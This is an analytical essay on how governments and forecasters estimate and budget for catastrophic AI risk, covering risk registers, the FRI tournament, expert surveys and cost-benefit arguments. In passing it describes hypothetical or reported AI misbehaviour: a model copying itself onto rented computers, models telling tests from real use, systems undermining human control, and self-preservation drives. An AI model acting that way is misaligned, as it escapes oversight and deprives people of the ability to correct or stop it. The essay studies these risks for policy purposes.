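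The chronic list suits AI risks such as job losses or a gradual rise in disinformation, but it suits loss of control much less well, because the government would need to respond the same day if an AI system escaped its developer's control. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate departmental register of AI risks covered loss of control (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The July edition kept AI as a chronic risk and noted that it can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

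Ministers have since begun planning outside the register. In October 2026 the minister for AI announced work on how government should respond when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, cause serious harm. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government was also considering how a cyber security bill could deal with loss of control, for example through the reporting of near misses. These reports would be especially useful because they supply evidence before a disaster happens. The register's method needs such evidence but rarely has it for AI.

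### An American law and six hazards

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The law required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, and to repeat it every ten years. It called for separate estimates of likelihood and consequences where experts could credibly give them. FEMA also had to add a strategy for keeping civilians alive to federal emergency plans, and test it in an exercise.

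The law covers threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization" (quoted in Sundaram and Mani, 2025, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*). The infrastructure criterion is much broader than the civilization criterion, since a long national power cut could meet the former. The law's examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. Sundaram and Mani could not tell how Congress had chosen them.

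RAND carried out the assessment for the government and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. Willis and colleagues examined the same hazards, with AI as the emerging technology. They judged that global catastrophic risk had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade. Human activity drives the increase, through nuclear weapons, climate change, the growing ability to engineer diseases, and AI. The risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes stays roughly constant.

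The evidence for these judgements was much better for eruptions and asteroid impacts than for nuclear war or AI. Willis and colleagues described the risk from AI as highly uncertain and gave much of their attention to how it might worsen the other dangers, for instance by helping someone make a pathogen or disrupting decisions about nuclear weapons. An official could reasonably use the report to decide which hazards need more research or better control, but it has no common scale for ranking all six.

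The law's strength is its 30-year horizon, six times as long as Britain's for natural hazards, but a report every ten years is too infrequent to keep up with AI. In March 2025, before FEMA could have done much with the assessment, President Trump ordered that more responsibility for emergency preparation move to state and local governments, although no state can do much about an asteroid or a supervolcano. The same order called for a National Risk Register of natural and malign risks to American infrastructure, which is closer to the British model and narrower in scope than the global dangers Congress had asked about in 2022.

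### Reporting disagreement about AI

Governments have also commissioned a scientific review of AI alone, the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated experts to its advisory panel. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence on what AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work, and leaves policy recommendations to governments.

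The 2025 edition defined loss of control as a hypothetical future situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It distinguished an active form, in which a system works to undermine human control, from a passive one, in which people stop supervising systems properly because they trust them too much or cannot follow what they do. It reported broad agreement that AI at the time could not cause such an outcome, but disagreement about the next several years. Some experts found active loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe.

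This wording is more informative than an average. If half the experts think a disaster has almost no chance of happening and half put the chance at 50%, an average of 25% matches nobody's opinion. A minister who reads about the split learns that the experts disagree about how AI will develop, and can ask what evidence would resolve the disagreement. But the report did not include how many experts held each view, so readers could pick whichever view suited them. A British official also could not have turned the three positions into a score from 1 to 5. Forecasting tournaments, in which people give numerical probabilities, are one attempt to provide such numbers.

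The 2026 edition kept the description of disagreement. It still judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, but said they were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without supervision. It also reported that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often, so a test might fail to reveal a dangerous ability. Officials can act on this change in the evidence without first agreeing on the odds of a catastrophe. But even an annual report dates quickly. Eight months later, Narayan was telling Parliament to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions.

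### Whose job it is

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2022), Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams interviewed people who dealt with risks from emerging technologies to learn how they thought about catastrophic risk. The interviewees included civil servants who worked for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and civil society groups.

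Nathan and Hyams grouped their interviewees' answers under four themes: scepticism, realism, influence and "governance outside of government". The last is the most relevant to anyone presenting a scenario, because national ministries are not the only bodies that control new technologies. The interviews led Nathan and Hyams to value reforms below the national level too. With mirror bacteria, for example, research funders and the scientists themselves acted before any legislature did.

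They also concluded that it is useful to treat catastrophic risks as one problem with a shared set of difficulties. In Britain, by contrast, each entry in the register belongs to a department, which gives somebody a duty to act. But a danger that crosses several departments, or that none has proposed, may have no owner. Interviews of this kind show how a selected group of officials see their work, but not how common those views are across a government.

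### Preparing without ranking the scenarios

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues in the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme, proposed that governments prepare for AI crises without first ranking them by probability. Their method, capability-based planning, comes from defence. Planners imagine many different crises, list what a government would need to be able to do in each, and prioritise the abilities that help in many of them or protect against the worst.

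One example is an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally order a cloud company to shut the computers down. If nobody can answer one of these questions, the government has found a gap in its preparations that it needs to fix.

The team chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyber attacks that use AI. For each kind, they varied three yes-or-no features, including whether someone intended the harm and whether the AI acted without human approval, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They did this to avoid the kind of bias found in an American list from the 2000s, in which 12 of 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism.

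They then listed 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing an AI model or coordinating with allies. For each capability in each scenario, a rater asks:

- Would it meet a need in this crisis?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help, and what harm might it cause to others?

Officials can apply different rules to the same answers. A cautious government might want abilities that help in many scenarios and do little damage in any. In the trial, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under that rule and most others. The ranking changed when the team counted only abilities that could alter the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32%.

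The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Its members did the rating themselves, and no capability received more than two ratings. They found that a government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance, and that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. If larger panels of experts agree, a government with most of the necessary capabilities might still fail because it lacks one. For now, the results mainly show how the method works.

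Governments already use capability-based planning for civil emergencies. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* combines it with likelihood ratings and a 30-year outlook. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 response capabilities in 2026, but Mengesha and colleagues found that no British body was responsible for working out which ones an AI crisis would need.

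The method does not remove probability altogether, because a team that counts every scenario equally has in effect decided how much each one matters. If it adds more scenarios about cyber attacks, abilities that help against cyber attacks will rank higher. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also accept that a government cannot use their ratings to decide how much to spend. A phone list of people to call at AI companies costs so little that almost any probability justifies it, but a finance ministry would want at least a rough idea of the odds before it paid for a standby force of specialists or a national system for shutting down computers.

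## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: asking forecasters for probabilities

In 2022 the American Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to produce the odds that a finance ministry would ask for. It brought together specialists and people with a record of accurate predictions, asked both groups how likely various disasters were, and had them debate their answers for four months. FRI's research director, the economist Ezra Karger, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that no one had done this systematically before. People had mostly quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates in *The Precipice*.

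### Four stages and an unusual way to pay

The tournament had 169 participants: 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, reverses these two numbers, but her tables include forecasts from 88 superforecasters.) Superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, mostly on political and economic questions resolved within two years. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers.

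FRI spent about six months on definitions, so that two forecasters who answered 10% would mean the same thing. It defined a "catastrophe" as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. "Extinction" included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage, FRI merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team looked at what other teams had predicted. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, writing more than five million words in total.

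An ordinary tournament pays whoever turns out to be right, but that doesn't work for questions about 2100, and nobody could collect a prize for predicting extinction. For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which Tetlock had recommended in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and whoever predicted the others most accurately scored highest. The hope is that careful people with the same evidence will reach similar answers, so predicting those answers requires careful thought too. But the method also rewards someone who simply knows what the group believes, even if the group is wrong. FRI paid separate prizes for persuasion, based on teammates' votes for the most useful comments and explanations.

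### What the two groups predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians, and Karger and Hadshar give the figures for each danger. In the rows about a single danger, "experts" means specialists in that danger.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
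| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% |

The experts and superforecasters agreed almost exactly about asteroids and other natural dangers, for which astronomers and geologists can count past events. They also made similar forecasts about global warming, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. They disagreed most about things that have never happened. The gap in percentage points was widest for AI, but the experts' probability of extinction by nuclear war was also about seven times the superforecasters'.

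Ord's estimates were higher still. He put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with 10% for AI, 3.3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. His figures should be somewhat higher because he counted any permanent loss of humanity's potential and looked ahead to 2120, but that can't explain the whole difference. The superforecasters put extinction by an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, about 330 times lower than Ord's figure, while their figure for nuclear war was close to his.

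A government that relied on Ord would therefore consider engineered pandemics 33 times as great a risk as nuclear war, while the superforecasters' estimates would make nuclear war the greater risk by a factor of seven. The superforecasters' pandemic figure is also weaker than their others, because it comes from a survey after the tournament, with no debate. FRI had left engineered pathogens out of the tournament because its funders worried about information hazards.

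The groups were closer on how to spend money. When FRI asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. When it asked about $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear war first and AI second. So people whose probability estimates differ eightfold can still agree on where extra money should go. But the question assumed that the money was already set aside for such risks, whereas a minister has to decide whether to take it from other uses, such as hospitals.

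### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, which they think would be puzzling if participants had calmly weighed the evidence. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported their existing beliefs, especially on questions where no result could prove them wrong. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

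There were also more ordinary reasons. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions. He noticed no participants with substantial machine learning expertise, and he couldn't get sceptics to look closely at recent progress, which many of them considered hype. Other participants remembered waiting more than a week for replies to their comments.

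FRI later tested whether more time would help forecasters agree. It recruited 22 people with opposite views on AI; one group's median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 25%, and the other's was 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. FRI also looked for events before 2030 that might resolve the disagreement, and found that the most informative one would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

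Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the worried group was about timing. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of an AI disaster within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. These figures include some outcomes short of extinction.

Karger also suspects that forecasters differ in outlook in ways that have little to do with AI. In the original tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, perhaps because they think society is fragile or that regulators usually respond badly. Officials are unlikely to get an agreed figure by holding another expert meeting.

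### Who agreed to take part

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider reducing extinction risk a top priority. According to a comment on FRI's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who volunteered for months of debate about existential risk and stayed to the end may therefore not be typical of their field.

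It is hard to say which way this biased the results. Karger thought the most worried experts might have stayed away because they were busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters who did join may have been more worried than average.

The groups were also small once FRI divided them by subject. Only 29 AI experts gave a figure for extinction by AI, and there were about ten nuclear experts. The five AI experts who were best at predicting other people's forecasts put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.24%, compared with a median of 3% for all AI experts. This could mean that better forecasters worry less, but the measure may partly reflect familiarity with a small community, because superforecasters did well on it mainly by predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been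 talking to for years.

### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

FRI also asked 912 college graduates some of the questions. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6%. For extinction by AI, it was 2%.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then completed the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

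The first answer for extinction was 5%, or 1 in 20, and the second was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. FRI had changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The list of rare events may have lowered the second set of answers, but the percentage format may also have raised the first, because few people think of writing 0.00001%.

An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. This is reasonable, but the tournament did not test it. Even if the effect were 750 times weaker than it was among the public, it would reduce the experts' 3% estimate for AI to 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000.

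In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A minister who sees either figure needs to know what people were asked, in what format, and what examples they saw first. The distortion happens when people produce the estimate, so printing "1 in 20" beside "5%" afterwards does not correct it. Forecast collectors would have to ask for estimates in both formats and report both answers.

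### The first questions to be settled

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

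All four results depended on the general pace of AI progress, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI, but more wrong about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, experts by more. Experts seem to have expected faster technological change than superforecasters did in both fields.

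Across all 38 questions, FRI found that the two groups were about equally accurate and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual participants were no more accurate than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to prefer a panel's figure to one famous scientist's.

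FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about any of the long-run risks. Someone can predict test scores well without having special insight into how governments would handle a dangerous machine.

The underestimate still matters for the AI figures. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from about 2% to 6% among the AI experts. By their own reasoning, faster progress should make both groups more worried, though most superforecasters would still consider extinction very unlikely.

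The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. FRI went back to a few participants in May 2023, and most kept their original views, but as of late 2026 the 0.38% estimate is four years old.

### Asking more researchers, and asking the machines

Surveys can reach far more people than a tournament, although respondents spend much less time on their answers. In one of the largest, from 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Campaigners and sceptics can therefore each accurately quote the average that suits them. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The question had no deadline, so its results are not directly comparable with the tournament's figures for 2100.

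Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its owners could always switch off, while those in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. About 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

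The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that clear explanations of such concepts would improve the debate. This may be right, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes anyone more worried, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme Field was affiliated with.

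In November 2026 a psychologist put the question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models from 33 developers (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human researchers gave. Loss of control was the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

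The 241 matching answers are not independent opinions, so they are weaker evidence than an official might assume. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Developers also often use similar methods to train models to respond in certain ways. Ten per cent is also Ord's figure for AI, so the models may largely be repeating a number that has been published many times.

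Kauk found two patterns that the repetition of published estimates does not fully explain. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave roughly the same best guess but a higher worst case. Kauk considers whether capable models' estimates might reflect information about their own abilities, but says that the results do not show this. Withholding published estimates from a model's training would be a better test. Until someone does that, a minister who asks a chatbot for a second opinion will probably get a version of the published estimates.

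### Whether a minister should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident by counting past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Neither method works for extinction by AI, which has no past cases and no accepted theory. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that expressing it as a percentage makes it look like a measurement.

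A forecaster's track record does not solve this, because nobody can build a record on events that have never happened. If humanity survives AI until 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction a 3% chance and one who gave it 0.38% will both look right, since both gave survival at least a 97% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's hunch is not good enough. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of views about the risk.

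Karger responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not they write them down. People at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is big enough to discuss, but seldom say how big. A ministry that refuses to name a probability and spends nothing is acting as though the risk were very small or impossible to reduce. If it states a figure, critics can at least see what they disagree with.

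This reply is right that a decision implies something about the odds, but it implies only that they are above or below a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of extinction by AI is above 1 in 10,000. A minister can approve it without choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, since both are far above the threshold. If another safeguard is worthwhile only above 1%, the experts' figure supports it and the superforecasters' figure does not. The decision would then depend on which panel the minister believes, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full. Karger himself recommends checking whether a decision changes when one group's figure replaces the other's. Given the experiment with odds, it would be prudent to try some much lower figures too.

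The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act already calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code does not define these methods and that specialists have not agreed on them. One approach they discuss is to divide a disaster into steps and revise the probability of each as new test results or incidents come in. This gives regulators something to check along the way, but experts still have to supply many of the starting probabilities, and getting well-calibrated ones from them is difficult.

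Even accurate forecasts may not be enough to persuade officials. Karger cites research on American intelligence agencies that collected forecasts from large groups of their own staff. The forecasts were good, but the agencies did not build them into their regular reports. Staff had little to gain by taking part, and decision-makers wanted explanations they could question. The tournament's written arguments may therefore be more useful to a government than its median forecasts. Some sceptics, for instance, expected regulators to keep AI away from critical systems, and a minister is better placed than any forecaster to know whether that will happen.

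## How much governments should pay: present lives and future generations as grounds for priority

A finance ministry has to put a value on the lives a safeguard might save before it can find the probability above which the safeguard is worth its cost. That probability depends heavily on whose lives the ministry counts. Longtermists count everyone who might ever live. Two researchers sympathetic to longtermism have proposed that governments count only their own citizens, as they already do when deciding whether to make a dangerous road safer.

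### Counting everyone who might live later

Bostrom's estimate that at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth leads to a startling sum. Suppose a project lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>. Then:

10<sup>16</sup> lives × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives

By Bostrom's most conservative estimate, which leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers, a reduction in existential risk far too small to measure would be worth as much as saving 100 million people. With both included, he estimates 10<sup>52</sup> lives.

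Nick Bostrom concludes that people who want to benefit humanity as a whole should usually try to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this "maxipok" and offers it as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral aims. Some researchers think it goes too far even for longtermists. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving the far future have comparable expected value.

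The calculation also depends on the moral assumptions that the value of lives can be added together, that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and that creating a new happy life is as good as saving an existing one. Many people reject the last assumption but may still want to prevent extinction for other reasons that Bostrom mentions, such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us, or loyalty to long projects like science and the pursuit of justice. But those reasons don't give a treasury a figure to compare with the cost of other spending, such as a hospital.

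### Counting only citizens alive now

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Officials estimate this value from surveys, from what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. The benefit of a safety measure is then:

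benefit = population × reduction in each person's risk of death × value of a statistical life

For a country of 340 million people, a reduction of 1 in 10,000 and a value of $10 million per life:

340 million × 1/10,000 × $10 million = $340 billion

The measure prevents 34,000 expected deaths and is worth buying at any price below $340 billion. In a country of five million people, the same reduction in risk is worth only $5 billion, so small countries have much less reason to pay for global safety by themselves.

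The formula works only for small changes in risk. Applied to the certain death of all 340 million people in the United States, it gives $3,400 trillion, which is roughly a hundred times the country's annual output and more than anyone could pay.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They propose a ten-year American package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

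With a world population below nine billion, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. The rest of the calculation is:

- Reduction in each American's risk: 0.1 × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 percentage points
- Expected American lives saved: 330 million × 0.055% = 181,500
- Value at $7 million per life: about $1.27 trillion
- Value today, discounted at 7% a year for ten years: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> ≈ $646 billion

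About 80% of this, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes even if nobody else counts.

Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures. Their $7 million value for a statistical life was the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range in 2021, when the department's main value was $11.8 million. Their 7% discount rate was the highest that American regulators had to use. With $11.8 million, a 3% rate and the 0.5-point reduction that they consider more realistic, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

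### Why they would leave future generations out

Shulman and Thornley's main objection to the longtermist argument is that it justifies too much spending. Under the ordinary formula, Bostrom's reduction of one millionth of a percentage point saves 3.4 expected American lives, worth $34 million. If each of Bostrom's 100 million lives is also worth $10 million, the same reduction is worth $1,000 trillion, several times what the whole world produces in a year.

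A government that took the larger figure seriously would have to accept almost any sacrifice. It might raise taxes steeply, cut pensions and medical care, pay scientists to stop any slightly dangerous work, and build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would soon remove such a government. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens will pay for their own safety, so it rarely justifies spending much more than that. It is also familiar to officials, since American presidents since Ronald Reagan have required agencies to use it for major regulations. Campaigners need only ask officials to extend it to catastrophes.

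Shulman and Thornley think this more modest policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the cheapest measures provide most of the reduction and leave less risk for later ones to remove. In their invented example, an engineered germ has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and an outbreak of that size has a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Whichever measure comes first removes half a percentage point of risk, but the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

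Refuges are harder to justify in this way because they would save hardly anyone alive today, though a well-stocked shelter might let a few thousand survivors rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges from what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. At $5 per American, that comes to $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists could try to raise the sum by persuading the public, but Shulman and Thornley want them to promise not to press governments, even in private, for more than citizens will support. They fear that people will otherwise suspect longtermists of planning to use the state against the present generation.

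A longtermist could answer that governments already do some things for posterity, such as protecting wilderness and storing nuclear waste safely, and that officials can mention future generations without accepting Bostrom's arithmetic. This is compatible with most of what Shulman and Thornley propose, because they limit how much a government should spend but still let a minister give several reasons for the spending.

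### What the $400 billion depends on

The least certain figure is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. They also acknowledge that experts disagree about whether some of the nuclear measures would help.

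The case for spending also depends on how high the risk is to begin with. Mostly using Ord's personal estimates, they put the chance of a global catastrophe at 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, a $400 billion package has to reduce it by about 0.06 points to cover its cost, which is a thirtieth of the risk per decade. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 9% chance that some disaster would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction. Their figure for a disaster that kills five billion people should lie between the two. If it were close to 1%, the risk per decade would be about 0.13%, and the package would have to remove almost half of it.

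A sceptical minister can still accept most of the package. About $300 billion of its roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley justify that part separately, without relying on any estimate of an unprecedented disaster. One study put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year that the pandemic measures cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent roughly one in five to justify their cost.

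The package includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, that money is well spent if it has at least a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. This claim is much easier to defend than the one for the whole package. Officials should therefore assess the costs and benefits of each measure separately, because a cheap and useful measure can make a package look worthwhile even when it includes an expensive one that does little.

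Spending on research is also easier to assess than a delay to AI, which would deprive people of whatever benefits the technology brings. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a benevolent planner who weighs very fast growth against the risk that AI takes over and humanity dies out. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk, and might prefer not to build the technology at all if some risk remained. The result reverses if well-being rises without limit as people get richer, because enormous wealth could then outweigh a chance of extinction. The planner's decision could therefore depend on how much better life would be with a thousand times today's income, a question on which few people have a settled opinion.

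### Small chances and distant years

The longtermist calculation multiplies a huge number by a tiny one, which exposes it to the "Pascal's mugging" objection. In a version that Cremer and Kemp retell, a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers a man 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that, even multiplied by the tiny probability that the offer is real, it outweighs the value of the wallet.

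Like Price, longtermists usually reply that the risk from AI is not tiny. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's related view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Both replies concern how likely the outcomes are, but a particular grant or law may have only a tiny chance of changing them, and the longtermist calculation can make even that chance seem well worth the cost. Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility test to screen out the most speculative risks. Cost-benefit analysis is less vulnerable to this problem because the payoff can't exceed the value of the people it counts.

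Discounting also shrinks the longtermist total. Economists value a future benefit below a present one, partly because money invested now would grow. At 3% a year, a life saved in 100 years counts for about a nineteenth of a life saved today, and a life saved in 1,000 years for about one seven-trillionth. Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future people would then add little to the total.

Many philosophers accept discounting for uncertainty, since a benefit may never arrive, but reject the idea that a life matters less just because it comes later. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of climate economics, allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, a life 1,000 years from now keeps about 37% of its weight. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought Stern's figure at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the same life keeps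 90%. The choice between 3% and 0.01% therefore matters far more than any dispute over how many people the Earth can support. The rate makes much less difference to Shulman and Thornley's argument, because the benefits they count arrive within ten years.

### When a higher risk makes prevention less valuable

If extinction is a reason to discount the future, people who think extinction is likely should discount it most. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this point in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one as well is (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

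v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose a government cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of survival rises by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of those that follow. The gain is:

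fr × v/r = fv

On this model, the value of halving the risk is the same however high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, while halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth 50 centuries. Both are worth half a century. A campaigner who doubles the estimated risk to make prevention sound more important therefore also halves the value of the future that prevention would protect.

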